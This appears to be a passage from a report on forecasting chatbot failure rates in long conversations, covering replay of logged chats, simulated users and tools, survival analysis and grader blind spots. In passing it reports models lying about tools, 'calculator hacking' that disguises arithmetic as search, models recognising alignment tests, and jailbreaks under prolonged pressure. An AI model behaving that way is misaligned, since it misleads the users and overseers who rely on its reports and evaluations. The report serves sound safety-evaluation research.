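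A separate worst-case search addresses this threat directly. Skilled testers or automated attackers get a fixed budget and try to make the model fail by any means, including the kind of prolonged pressure that eventually caused failures in the models Salmani and Lewis tested. The search does not take into account how often such conversations occurred in the past. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues similarly distinguish reliability, which depends on usage, from security, which normally starts from an explicit description of the attacker.

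Testers who search for an attack and find one that works 60 percent of the time still don't know how many users will find it. Security researchers have long looked for a measure closer to a failure rate, as Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues did in *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security*. *A Quantitative Approach to Computer Security from a Dependability Perspective* discusses measuring the effort an attacker puts in before a breach, allowing for skill and experience. For a chatbot, that could mean reporting that an expert needed 40 hours to find a working attack. This is much more useful than a success rate alone, although other users can skip those 40 hours once someone posts the attack online.

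A company that needs both a forecast and a warning should run both kinds of test and report the results separately. If 9,000 conversations drawn from the profile fail 0.25 percent of the time and 1,000 from a search fail 40 percent of the time, the pooled rate is 4.2 percent, which describes neither ordinary traffic nor a determined attacker. Tests drawn from the profile can also help find faults, and according to *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025), they sometimes find more than tests that experts direct at suspected weaknesses.

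### When the shares are uncertain

Even the natural rate of hostile use is only an estimate, and a company can carry that uncertainty through by using a range of profiles. Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, a November paper on systems built from several cooperating models, do this with the *imprecise Dirichlet model*. If m of M logged conversations are of one kind, the expected share of that kind lies between

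m / (M + s) and (m + s) / (M + s)

The number s sets how much weight to give beliefs held before seeing the log. It works like adding s conversations of unknown kind to the log. The lower limit assumes that none of them are of the kind in question, and the upper limit assumes that all of them are. Values of 1 or 2 are common.

Suppose labellers read 20 of the imaginary assistant's longest conversations and find 16 benign without persistence, 2 benign with persistence and 2 hostile. For this example only, the three kinds fail 1, 5 and 30 percent of the time. The plain weighted average is 4.3 percent. With s = 2, the lowest failure rate comes from giving both extra conversations to the safest kind, and the highest from making both hostile:

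lowest = (16 × 1% + 2 × 5% + 2 × 30% + 2 × 1%) / 22 = 4.0%

highest = (16 × 1% + 2 × 5% + 2 × 30% + 2 × 30%) / 22 = 6.6%

With ten times as many labelled conversations in the same proportions, the interval shrinks to between 4.3 and 4.6 percent.

That second interval is too narrow to use as a forecast because it shows how much the result depends on prior beliefs but leaves out sampling error. When 20 of 200 sampled conversations are hostile, the true share could easily be from about 6 to 15 percent. If the two benign kinds keep their proportions, the failure rate would be between 3.2 and 5.7 percent, or about 630 to 1,150 failures a week in this class. Labelling errors would widen this range further, as would sampling several conversations from the same user.

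The shares matter more when the failure rates are further apart. Tunctürk and colleagues assumed a profile for their test system instead of estimating one from logs. When they replaced a fixed share of 20 percent with a range from 5 to 35 percent, their interval for the failure rate widened from 2.6 to 3.8 percentage points. Most of the width still came from uncertainty about how often the models failed. Failure rates probably differ more between hostile and benign conversations than between the two kinds of task in that study, so uncertainty about the shares should matter more for a chatbot.

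The formula also assumes that the log is representative of future use, which may not hold when attackers adapt. Larger samples don't fix this, but testers can add scenarios. If a jailbreak goes viral and hostile users make up half of the longest conversations, the example's failure rate rises to 15.7 percent. If their share stays at 10 percent but all of them adopt an attack that works 60 percent of the time, it rises to 7.3 percent. Testers can get the 60 percent figure from a worst-case search, but they can't estimate the chance of either scenario from past logs.

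Planning for a range of profiles need not reduce reliability much. In a numerical example in *Robust Dynamic Selection of Tested Modules in Software Testing* (2013), a test plan designed for an uncertain profile achieved an expected reliability of 0.477, compared with 0.481 for a plan made with perfect knowledge of the profile.

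## Producing long test conversations

With a usage profile, a company knows how many long, persistent and hostile conversations its tests should include, but it still has to produce them. It can replay recorded conversations, have a language model play the user, or pay people to chat with the new model.

A *replay* starts from a *prefix*, the part of a recorded conversation up to and including a chosen user message. The new model writes the next reply, and testers examine it. The user's messages are real, but they respond to an older model, and the recorded user can't react to anything the new model writes. Simulated users and human testers can react, but they may not behave like the company's actual users.

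| | Replayed logs | Simulated users | Human testers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Realism | Real messages, written to an older model | Often too wordy, polite and cooperative | Real people, usually playing a role |
| Does the user react to the new model? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Cost of testing at turn 300 | One new reply | About 600 generated messages | Several hours of paid work |
| Privacy | Requires users' conversations | Can work without them | Requires only the testers' consent |

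### OpenAI's Deployment Simulation

The best-documented replay method is Deployment Simulation, which OpenAI published in June 2026. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe it in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They take recent conversations with a model already in use, pick user messages uniformly at random, and delete everything after each chosen message. The new model then writes one reply to each shortened conversation. An automated audit searches these replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, and a language model grades each reply for the known kinds. The share of replies with a given failure is the forecast of the new model's rate of that failure, and OpenAI can check this forecast against real traffic after release.

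The method samples messages rather than conversations, so long conversations get extra weight. The forecast is a rate per reply, and a company that wants a rate per conversation can't use it directly.

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering the reasoning versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. They included only users who let OpenAI use their conversations to improve models, and removed identifying information automatically. They left out temporary chats, business accounts, the Codex coding agent and any conversation with an attached file. Leaving out conversations with files may have removed many long ones, because people working on a long document or project probably attach files more often than others.

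### How accurate the forecasts were

The study tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. For nine of them, Williams and colleagues could compare the forecasts with OpenAI's usual tests, which use difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. Across three model changes, there were 13 cases where the real rate of one of these nine kinds rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. Deployment Simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92 percent), and the difficult prompts did so in seven (54 percent).

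That gap is partly due to extremist content, which accounts for three of the 13 cases. None of the models gave an unsafe reply to the difficult prompts on extremism, so those prompts predicted no change and counted as wrong each time. Without extremism, Deployment Simulation is still ahead, with nine out of ten against seven out of ten, but with so few cases the difference could easily be luck.

A forecast that takes much less work is to assume that the new model will fail as often as the previous one. Deployment Simulation did not beat this overall for GPT-5.4. It was closer for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but its average score on the measure the researchers had chosen in advance was slightly worse. It did better in eight of the 11 cases where rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but a company doesn't know before release which rates will change.

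The table shows some of the best and worst forecasts, in failures per 100,000 replies.

| Kind of misbehaviour | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate for GPT-5.2 | Actual rate for GPT-5.4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Helping with violent crime | 15.9 | 25.0 | 15.9 |
| Lying about tools | 198.2 | 65.0 | 206.8 |
| Fabricating facts | 127.2 | 267.7 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 10.6 | 12.6 | 32.1 |
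| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 11.0 | 35.2 |

Calculator hacking means using a web browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as though the arithmetic were a search. The forecast of its rate was 21 times too low, and it predicted a fall when the rate tripled. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that errors this large limit how far anyone can rely on the method. They trace most of the large errors to differences between the simulation and the system that runs ChatGPT, which better engineering could reduce. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a much smaller median error, a factor of 1.5.

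The researchers registered one set of forecasts before GPT-5.4's release in March, then improved the simulation and registered new ones in April, after the release but before looking at the results. The forecasts for the earlier models were all retrospective. The finding that the automated audit would have discovered calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release was also retrospective, but it is still a good sign, because calculator hacking was the only new kind of misalignment OpenAI found in ChatGPT traffic over the period.

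Outside researchers usually can't get a company's logs, so Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with 100,000 conversations from WildChat. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, which is surprisingly good for data two to three years old. The replays also identified the model with the lower failure rate 64 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

WildChat is much less useful for long conversations. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, report that about two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user turns. Prediction errors were about 37 times as large for six kinds of misbehaviour connected with agents' work, such as lying about tools, as for the rest. The WildChat test also replaced only the last reply in each randomly chosen conversation, so long conversations got no extra weight.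 If conversation lengths matched the imaginary assistant's, a sample of 100,000 conversations would include only 200 with more than 50 turns.

### Whether the model notices the test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with real users. OpenAI reports that this has already influenced the results of some alignment tests. Replay should reduce the problem, because everything up to the new reply comes from an actual conversation.

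Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete transcripts and asked whether each came from real use or a test. It labelled 5.4 percent of real conversations as tests, compared with 5.1 percent of replayed conversations and at least 98.9 percent of transcripts from each group of traditional tests. The obvious clues were exam-style questions and requests for a particular solution file. Some of the real conversations it mislabelled came from users trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with school assignments.

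The researchers also searched the model's reasoning for remarks about being in an alignment test. These appeared in 0.018 percent of real conversations and 0.007 percent of replays, but in 26.8 percent of a group of alignment tests for scheming.

In these comparisons, GPT-5.2 continued its own earlier conversations. A new model has to continue conversations containing an older model's replies, which it might treat as unusual. The forecasts for GPT-5.4 suggest this is not a serious problem. When GPT-5.4 continued GPT-5.2's conversations, it mentioned being tested in 2.7 of every 100,000 replies, close to the 2.2 later seen in real use. The study did not include chats with simulated users, which a model may more easily recognise as tests.

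### What one new reply leaves out

In a replay at turn 60, the older model wrote the previous 59 replies. If the new model has a habit that slowly makes conversations go wrong, that habit has had no chance to act. The new model's failure rate after a given history may be exactly right, while the mix of histories is wrong:

replay estimate = average, over the older model's histories, of the new model's chance of failing next

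rate after release = average, over the new model's own histories, of the same chance

*From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) draws the same distinction for training, between learning from logged histories and learning from histories that the model's own behaviour produces. *AMemGym* (2026) makes a similar objection to memory tests that use recorded conversations.

Suppose the imaginary assistant sometimes starts to agree with a user's false belief about their health, and never recovers. Until it first slips in this way, the old version has a 1 in 3,000 chance of doing so in each reply, and the new version has a 1 in 600 chance. After slipping, the new version gives dangerous advice in 20 percent of replies, compared with 1 percent otherwise. By turn 60, the old version has slipped in 1.9 percent of conversations and the new one in 9.4 percent. Replay would therefore give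 an estimate of 1.4 percent for the new version's rate of dangerous advice at turn 60, but the true rate is 2.8 percent. If the new version slipped less often than the old one, replay would overestimate the rate.

The example assumes that earlier replies matter a lot. In *Beyond Borrowed Histories*, Zhu, Du and colleagues (2026) tested their effect in a small experiment with chatbots that play fictional characters. They took five real conversations of more than 20 turns, kept the user's messages and the plot, and rewrote the character's earlier replies to make them better or worse. Four other models then continued the conversations. Better histories raised the models' average score by about 0.21 on a five-point scale, and worse ones lowered it by about 0.13. These effects on general quality are modest, but they are in the same direction as the 14-point gap that Ye and colleagues found when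 models tracked revised plans.

Williams and colleagues have better evidence on how much the conversation histories matter in ordinary use. They used the same simulation software to have GPT-5.4 continue conversations from GPT-5.2's deployment and then from GPT-5.4's own. If the software had reproduced ChatGPT perfectly, the largest remaining error for any kind of misbehaviour would have been a factor of about 2.5. That error includes the effects of different users and topics as well as different earlier replies, so the older model's replies did not distort the forecast much for most kinds of misbehaviour.

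OpenAI also tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments and found no meaningful improvement in its estimates. It doesn't report how many turns it simulated, who played the user, or which failures it examined. The result is a good reason to start with the one-reply method, which takes less compute, when forecasting the overall rates of fairly common failures. Simulating several turns could still help with other failures, and OpenAI suggests that it may become important for making the method more realistic.

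The result is particularly weak evidence about rare failures in long sessions, because these barely affect the overall rate. In the imaginary assistant, conversations of more than 50 turns contain 7.7 percent of all turns. If a failure were equally common everywhere and drift then doubled its rate in those conversations, the overall rate would rise by only 7.7 percent, far less than the method's typical error. Drift would have to make the failure about 7.5 times as common in those conversations to raise the overall rate by half. Sampling also limits the method, since OpenAI doesn't expect it to measure anything rarer than one message in 200,000.

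A better experiment would use only long conversations, have the new model write 20 or 50 replies in each, and compare its failure rate with the rate at the same depth in replays where it writes only one reply. A person or another model would have to write the user's messages.

### How simulated users differ from people

Language models can play users cheaply, but by default they don't imitate them very well. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) selected 1,000 real conversations in which the user spent at least four turns on one task, and had seven simulators attempt the same tasks. The real users averaged seven turns and wrote an average of 150 words per conversation. GPT-5.2, playing a character invented for the task, also averaged seven turns but wrote 2,102 words. At those rates, over 100 turns a real user would write about 2,100 words and the simulated one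 about 30,000, so matching the number of turns does not match the amount of text.

The simulated users also praised the chatbot more, expressed more joy and volunteered more about themselves. By contrast, UserLM, a model trained on real users' messages, wrote too little, at only 90 words per conversation, and used a much narrower vocabulary than the real users.

Such differences can make a chatbot look more capable than it is. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, recruited 451 people to play airline and shop customers in 165 tasks, then ran the same tasks with 31 simulators. The customer-service agent succeeded 63.6 percent of the time with people and up to 77.8 percent with a simulator. At that highest rate, the agent failed about two-fifths less often than it did with people.

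People were often brief and sometimes blunt. They sent short messages in 29 percent of turns and were polite in 15 percent, compared with 1 percent and 49 percent for GPT-4o when it simulated the user. The simulators were also less likely to blame the agent when things went badly, and several changed their approach more often than people did. This makes them a weaker test of how an agent handles persistent users, because a user who politely tries something else is easier to deal with than one who keeps repeating the original demand.

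Instructing a simulator to act more human does not reliably make it more realistic. When Zhou and colleagues rewrote one simulator's instructions to reflect what they had learned, some of its habits became more realistic, but its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on a scale of 0 to 100. Models trained to imitate users did no better on these tasks. The agent succeeded less often with them than with people, probably because they struggled to follow the complicated role, not because they were more lifelike.

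Using several simulators may make simulated users more like real ones. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) sorted conversations into 500 groups by user behavior and compared how often real and simulated users fell into each group. On a measure where 0 means identical, two sets of real users differed by 0.028 on coding tasks. The best of 24 simulators differed from real users by 0.246, almost nine times as much, and the gaps were larger for writing. Most simulators behaved similarly, but combining two that behaved differently produced a mix closer to real users than either was alone.

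These comparisons mostly cover conversations of a few turns, so they give little idea of how a simulated user would compare with a person at turn 100.

### A bank's simulated customers

Nubank, a Brazilian digital bank, compared simulated customers with its real ones in *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026). The study used 4,000 real conversations with the bank's card-delivery agent and 1,000 simulated ones, divided equally among four versions of the agent. Two of the researchers work for Guardrails AI, which sells the simulator, Snowglobe.

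| | Real customers | Simulated customers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Median user turns | 3 | 6 |
| Conversations with at most two user turns | 36.8% | 16.4% |
| Conversations with at least eight user turns | 10.6% | 25.2% |
| Upper end of the lengths | 95th percentile of 10 turns | Cap of 8 turns |
| Median words from the customer | 19 | 111 |

The typical simulated conversation had twice as many turns as the typical real one, but all the simulated conversations stopped by turn eight, while real customers sometimes needed ten turns. Simulating more conversations would therefore not have helped. Seven of the bank's experts read a mixture of 50 real and 50 simulated conversations, and correctly identified 42 of the real ones and 35 of the simulated ones.

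The simulation was still useful for choosing between versions. It identified the best and worst of the four and swapped the middle two, so five of the six pairs were in the right order. A simpler simulator, a language model following a prompt, ranked the best version last. Four versions are too few to establish how reliable Snowglobe's rankings are, but a later live test gives them some support. Nubank tried 29 configurations of a successor agent in more than 16,000 simulated conversations and chose a different model as a result. With real customers, the share of cases resolved without a request for a person rose by 8.8 percentage points.

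The simulated failure scores were less accurate than the ranking. For the worst version, the average score across five kinds of failure was 0.556 in simulation and 0.437 with real customers. A company could reasonably use a simulator like this to decide which version to try next, but not to forecast how many failures its customers will see.

### When a simulated user should stop

Snowglobe ends a conversation when the simulated customer has reached their goal, the goal seems out of reach, or the conversation hits a limit. Most simulators use some version of these rules. A limit is necessary to control costs, but a quarter of Nubank's simulated conversations reached the limit, so nobody knows how long they would have lasted. Testers should record such conversations as cut off rather than as completed without a failure.

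Small errors in the stopping rule have a large effect on long conversations. Suppose the imaginary assistant's users who reach turn 51 have a 98 percent chance of continuing after each turn. They will average 100 turns in total, as in the length profile, and 37 percent of them will reach turn 100. If simulated users have a 95 percent chance instead, only 8 percent will reach turn 100.

Zhu and colleagues trained a separate simulator on each of five people's chats, about 1,000 turns per person, with a quit signal at the end of each naturally finished session so that the simulator would learn when to stop. A judge then tried to tell the simulators' messages from the real person's, and picked the simulator's as human 56 percent of the time, against 18 percent for a prompted model. An ideal imitation would score 50 percent. The test left out the quit signals, so it doesn't show whether the simulators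 stopped at the right time.

Copying the length from the logs, by telling a simulated user to stay for exactly 60 turns, can make a test unrealistic. The recorded user may have stayed that long because the old model kept getting the answer wrong. If the new model gets it right at turn 5, the conversation should end there. *Controllable User Simulation* (2026) calls this kind of mistake look-ahead bias. A simulator trained with labels that describe the whole conversation learns to act on things that haven't happened yet, and can fail when the tested model behaves differently from the one in the logs. The paper's remedies include using only traits fixed before the conversation starts, and giving instructions step by step, based on what has happened so far.

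A suitable trait for a persistent user would be the number of refusals they will tolerate. The logs contain only partial information about this, because someone who got an answer on the third attempt might otherwise have given up after the fourth or carried on to the twentieth.

A sensible check is to run the simulator against the old model first, because the company already knows how long real conversations with that model last. If the simulated lengths match the logs, testers can switch to the new model without changing the stopping rule, and treat any change in length as a test result rather than an error to correct.

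### Keeping the simulated user in character

A simulated user is also a language model in a long conversation, so it can drift too. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites research in which models drifted noticeably from their instructions within eight rounds. One proposed explanation is that the instructions carry less weight as the conversation gets longer. If a simulated hostile user gradually turns into a helpful assistant, the tested model will seem to recover in later turns only because the pressure has gone.

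The simulated attacker in Salmani and Lewis's experiment may have drifted in this way, since its messages looked safer as conversations went on. If so, a steadier attacker could have done more damage.

Two language models can also lead each other into behavior that neither would show with a person. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) links this to the absence of a human, without whom a model may settle into the character its training reinforced most. In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), GPT-5 played the user in conversations with the open model Qwen 3 32B, with 100 conversations on each of several subjects. Qwen's internal activity stayed close to its normal assistant character in conversations about coding but moved well away from it in those about therapy or philosophy. A tester who sees such a change needs to know whether the simulated user changed too.

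*SPASM* (2026) measures how far a simulator drifts from its character by asking it about the character's concerns, emotions and motivation before the conversation and at intervals during it. The researchers turn each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then calculate how far the later answers have moved from those given before the conversation.

Asking a simulator to describe its character can miss the most important kind of drift, which is in the messages it writes. *Stable Personas* (2026) found that models' descriptions of their characters stayed stable over long conversations, while the visible signs of strong and moderate personalities faded. A simulator may therefore still describe itself as a furious customer while writing pleasant messages. It is safer to have a separate grader read the simulated user's messages, without seeing the simulator's instructions, and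 rate how persistent or hostile they are at, say, turns 10, 50 and 100.

Using fixed rules to make some of the simulated user's decisions can prevent drift. *TurnFlow* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that a simulator left to improvise sometimes wandered from its scenario or revealed facts too early. In the paper's design, one language model reads the tested model's reply and notes what it did, such as asking a question or breaking a rule. Fixed rules then choose the user's next move, and another language model puts it into words. A hostile user built this way would keep pressing even if the conversation had become agreeable, because the rules require it. However, the simulated user can only do things that the designers thought of.

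### Simulating an agent's tools

A test of an agent also requires systems for the agent to act on. A company can't safely use live ones, because an unreleased model might wrongly delete files or send emails. Instead, another language model can make up the result of each tool call, such as the contents of a file or an error message.

Williams and colleagues tested this on about 120,000 recorded sessions in which OpenAI employees had used Codex. A judge based on GPT-5.4 tried to tell a real continuation from a simulated one. With a basic tool simulator, the judge mistook the simulated continuation for the real one 11.6 percent of the time. When the researchers gave the simulator the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool results and read-only access to network services, the figure rose to 49.5 percent, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing.

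The original session helps most when the new model does roughly what the old one did. It can supply the same results for the same tool calls and reproduce a temporary network fault, which matters because unexpected failures often provoke misbehaviour. But a new model that acts differently will soon make calls for which the session has no recorded results, and much of the reason for testing the model is to see what it does differently. When OpenAI replayed some of its agent incidents in 2026, it cautioned that the model might not repeat the same actions, partly because the reconstructed environment was imperfect.

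The simulated tool results also have to stay consistent. Alcobaça and colleagues require that a customer record look the same if the agent checks it twice and has changed nothing in between. Consistency is harder to maintain over longer trajectories. If each simulated result had a 0.5 percent chance of contradicting an earlier one, 63 percent of trajectories with 200 tool calls would contain at least one contradiction, which the agent might take as a sign that it is being tested. Simulated tools also cannot reveal faults in the real ones, so Nubank's simulations did not test its actual databases or their delays.

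### Human testers and mixed methods

Human testers are the best check on a simulator, but they are too slow to produce many long conversations. At one minute per turn, a 300-turn conversation takes five hours, and a hundred of them take 500 hours. Snowglobe produced a hundred conversations in under ten minutes, though none was longer than eight turns. Paid testers also have less at stake than real users. The people in the airline tasks were not about to miss a flight, and nobody can ethically recruit people in a mental health crisis to test whether a chatbot makes the crisis worse.

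Zhou and colleagues therefore recommend running most comparisons with simulators and having people repeat a smaller set that includes easy and hard tasks from every area. If the simulated and human tests rank the models the same way, the simulated results deserve more trust. For long conversations, the smaller set should include some that go well past turn 50, because a simulator that seems human for five turns may seem less human later.

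A company can also combine replay with simulation by having a simulated user continue a real conversation after its first 40 turns. The simulator then has 40 of that person's messages to imitate, and the new model writes more than one reply. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026) tests simulators in a similar way with recorded coding sessions. Each simulator writes the user's next reply or next three replies, and a judge compares them with what the real user wrote. Another test changes the coding agent's behavior, based on actions that the real user had corrected or undone, to find out whether the simulator responds to the change.

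The first 40 turns of a mixed conversation still come from the old model, so testers also need some conversations in which the new model writes every reply.

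## Scoring a long conversation

Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice in its fourth and fifth replies, corrects itself in the sixth, and then behaves well until the user leaves after turn ten. Testers could score this conversation in four ways, each correct but measuring something different: by the share of bad replies (one in five), by whether the conversation contains a failure (it does), by the last reply alone (a pass), or by the time to first failure (turn 4).

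| Score | Question it answers | What it leaves out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Failure rate per turn | How often is a reply bad? | Whether the bad replies come from many conversations or a few |
| Any failure in the conversation | How many conversations contain a failure? | When it happened and how often it recurred |
| Last reply only | How did the conversation end? | Earlier harm, even if the user acted on it |
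| Time to first failure | How long does the model hold out? | Everything afterwards, including recovery |

In *SaFeR-Steer*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) scored the same dialogues in several ways. They trained two small open models, which handle images and text, to resist users who approach a harmful goal over several turns. They compared each trained model with its original version on 3,227 dialogues of one to ten turns.

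| Model | Any unsafe reply | Unsafe last reply | Estimated to fail by turn 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Smaller model, original | 82% | 56% | 94% |
| Smaller model, trained | 32% | 2.6% | 32% |
| Larger model, original | 68% | 44% | 87% |
| Larger model, trained | 28% | 3.4% | 29% |

After training, the smaller model was about 22 times safer when judged by the last reply in each dialogue. The share of its dialogues containing any unsafe reply fell much less, from about four-fifths to nearly a third. The trained models often recovered after a failure, which is valuable, but a company that looked only at last replies would greatly overestimate the improvement.

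For some products, it is still right to score only the last reply. A programmer who ends up with working code may not care that the third attempt crashed. But a user seeking medical advice may have acted on a bad reply before the correction arrived.

Testers can also report several scores together. *TAF-MED* (2026) tests models in three-turn conversations with users who say they intend to treat themselves. It reports how many conversations contain an unsafe reply, how many turn unsafe after a safe first reply, and how often the model recovers.

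### Hazard, censoring and survival

Time to first failure is hard to average because most conversations end before any failure. Excluding those conversations would discard most of the data, and counting them as permanently safe would be wrong because a conversation that ended at turn 3 is no evidence about turn 40. Medical researchers use survival analysis to handle the same problem with patients who leave a trial alive.

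The *hazard* at a given turn is the probability that the first failure occurs at that turn, given that none has occurred before. *Censoring* occurs when observation ends before any failure, for example because the user left or the test reached its limit.

The *Kaplan–Meier estimate* uses both. For each turn, or range of turns, testers count the conversations that reach it without a failure (n) and the first failures that occur in it (d). The hazard is d/n, so the chance of getting through is 1 − d/n. Multiplying these chances gives the share of conversations that would still be free of failure at turn t:

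survival to turn t = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × … × (1 − dₜ/nₜ)

A censored conversation counts towards n for every turn it reached and then drops out.

Suppose a company observes 1,000 conversations. Four fail within ten turns, and 50 others continue past turn ten. Two of those longer conversations fail by turn 50.

| Turns | Conversations at risk | First failures | Hazard | Survival from the start |
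| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 to 10 | 1,000 | 4 | 0.4% | 0.996 |
| 11 to 50 | 50 | 2 | 4% | 0.996 × 0.96 = 0.956 |

The raw failure rate is 6 in 1,000, or 0.6 percent. The survival estimate implies that about 4.4 percent of conversations would fail if every user stayed for 50 turns. The company needs the raw rate to forecast failures in traffic where most people leave early. But if a new version has the same hazards and more people stay longer, the raw rate will rise towards 4.4 percent.

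The calculation assumes that users leave only at the end of an interval, so all 50 were still present when the two failures happened. If 30 had left before either failure, only 20 conversations would have been at risk. The hazard would then be 10 percent, and the final estimate 10.4 percent instead of 4.4 percent. Testers with turn-by-turn logs can avoid this assumption by counting the conversations still at risk at each turn.

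Testers would still have only two late failures. For 2 failures out of 50, the 95 percent confidence interval for the failure rate is about 0.5 to 14 percent. The estimate also stops at the last turn that any conversation reached, and extending it requires more assumptions.

### Users who leave or stay for a reason

The Kaplan–Meier estimate assumes that users who left would have faced the same risk of failure at each later turn as those who stayed. In the example, 946 users left by turn ten without a failure, and the estimate assumes that 4 percent of them would have encountered one by turn 50 had they stayed.

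The company's failure counts can't establish what share of all conversations would fail by turn 50 without an assumption about the 946 people who left. If they left because the chatbot was getting confused, and 20 percent of them would have met a failure, the overall figure would be 19.5 percent. If they left because they had their answer, and only 0.5 percent would have met a failure, it would be 1.1 percent. The company's counts would be identical in both cases. They are compatible with any figure from 0.6 percent, if none of the 946 would have met a failure, to 95.2 percent, if all of them would.

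Users may also keep chatting because of the failure, as some of the 19 people with harmful logs may have done. This raises the failure rate per turn and moves the conversation into a longer length class, but it does not affect the survival estimate, which excludes everything after the first failure.

The survival estimate overstates the failure rate across all users if users stay because of an early stage of the failure that the grader doesn't yet count, such as increasing flattery. The users who remain are then at higher risk than those who leave.

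A company can partly correct for users leaving early by recording what happened just before they left, such as complaints or repeated questions, and giving more weight to similar users who stayed. This corrects only for reasons for leaving that appear in the logs. With simulated users, testers can fix the length of each conversation in advance so that it doesn't depend on how the conversation is going, but this makes the users less realistic.

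### Three survival studies

Three recent studies have applied survival analysis to language models, but none of them included users who could end the conversation early. *Time-to-Inconsistency* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, October 2025) put 700 exam-style questions to nine models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Whenever a model answered correctly, it received up to eight follow-up messages meant to make it change its answer, for example by appealing to experts or by being rude. The event was the first answer inconsistent with the correct one, and conversations were censored only at the eight-round limit.

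The data covered 36,951 turns. In the 140 conversations that the researchers set aside to check their predictions, the model gave way 88 times, on average in round 5.7. A message that differed greatly in meaning from the previous one sharply raised the hazard of the model giving way. Change accumulated over the whole conversation seemed to lower that hazard, which Li and colleagues interpret as the model adapting. That interpretation is doubtful because some of their statistical models summarise change over each conversation, and longer conversations have more time to accumulate it. The high totals may therefore be a result of the model holding out longer rather than the cause.

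They conclude that the hazard is not constant, but their formal test supports the narrower claim that the effect of an abrupt change depends on when it comes. They also infer that risk accelerates under pressure, because models that allowed for this made better predictions in the later rounds.

In their April 2026 study, Hu and colleagues counted a dialogue as failed at the first reply to score below 2 on a safety scale from −3 to 3. The grader's instructions give a bare refusal a score of 0, so an unexplained "no" counted as a safety failure. The researchers also tried other cut-offs. With the standard cut-off of 2, 4 percent of dialogues lasted ten turns without a failure before training and 71 percent did after it. When only harmful replies counted as failures, the figures were 9 and 80 percent, so the benefit of training does not depend on counting bare refusals as failures. The timing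 of failures is harder to interpret, because many dialogues opened safely and became more hostile later.

*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, September 2026) has the clearest evidence about the shape of the hazard. The study adapted the marshmallow test, in which children can eat one treat now or wait for two. At each of 20 steps, an agent could wait or take a smaller reward, which ended the episode and counted as the event. The researchers ran 84,540 trajectories with eight models, varying factors such as the agent's assigned age and whether it could see what other agents did.

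About 6.2 percent of agents took the reward at the first step, and 17.6 percent had taken it by the end. If the remaining agents had kept taking it at the first-step rate, the total would have reached 72 percent. Their average rate over the later steps was about 0.7 percent per step, roughly a ninth of the first-step rate.

The average hazard can fall even if each agent's own hazard never changes, so a falling hazard does not necessarily mean that any agent becomes more reliable. Agents told to act as children were far more likely to take the reward than those told to act as adults. As the impatient agents drop out, the patient ones make up more of the remaining group, which lowers the average hazard.

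But a mixture of agents with constant hazards can only produce a falling curve, so it cannot explain everything that Bogdanov and colleagues found. GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku had nearly flat hazards, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek 3.1 had an early spike. Llama 3.1 8B and Devstral Small had an early peak and another late in the episode. The late peak means that the hazard rose for some agents.

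The constant 1-in-3,000 chance of failure used earlier for the imaginary assistant is therefore a simplification, and testers should not assume it for a real model. They also cannot take a hazard curve from these studies, because abandoning a correct answer, giving an unsafe reply and taking a permitted reward are very different events, and none of the tests went beyond 20 steps.

### Failures that graders miss

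All of these scores depend on a grader, usually another language model, recognising a failure. Some failures are visible only when the grader compares turns, as when a model contradicts an earlier answer or forgets an instruction. *RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 language models as graders on failures of this kind. Each model read two conversations, one with a single flaw in one turn, and had to identify the worse conversation, the flawed turn and the type of flaw. Weaker graders tended to put all flaws into the same category.

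A grader can notice failures that the scoring form doesn't capture. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied an agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. In one batch of 100 test conversations, human reviewers confirmed 23 defects while the automatic check reported none. Many of the defects involved several turns. In one test scenario, a customer mentions a dairy allergy and then asks to confirm the order anyway, so the agent has to remember what is already in the cart.

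The grader wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125 of 220 conversations, but its form had only three headings: intent, brand voice and personalisation. It filed 113 of the 114 notes about order confirmation or the contents of the cart under brand voice. The pass/fail check did not use any of the three headings and tested only for crashes and violations of a few fixed rules. The low catch rate was therefore due more to the pipeline's design than to the grader's ability.

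Human reviewers also miss failures. When two people independently read the same 80 conversations, one found defects in 15 and the other in 9, and only 8 conversations were on both lists.

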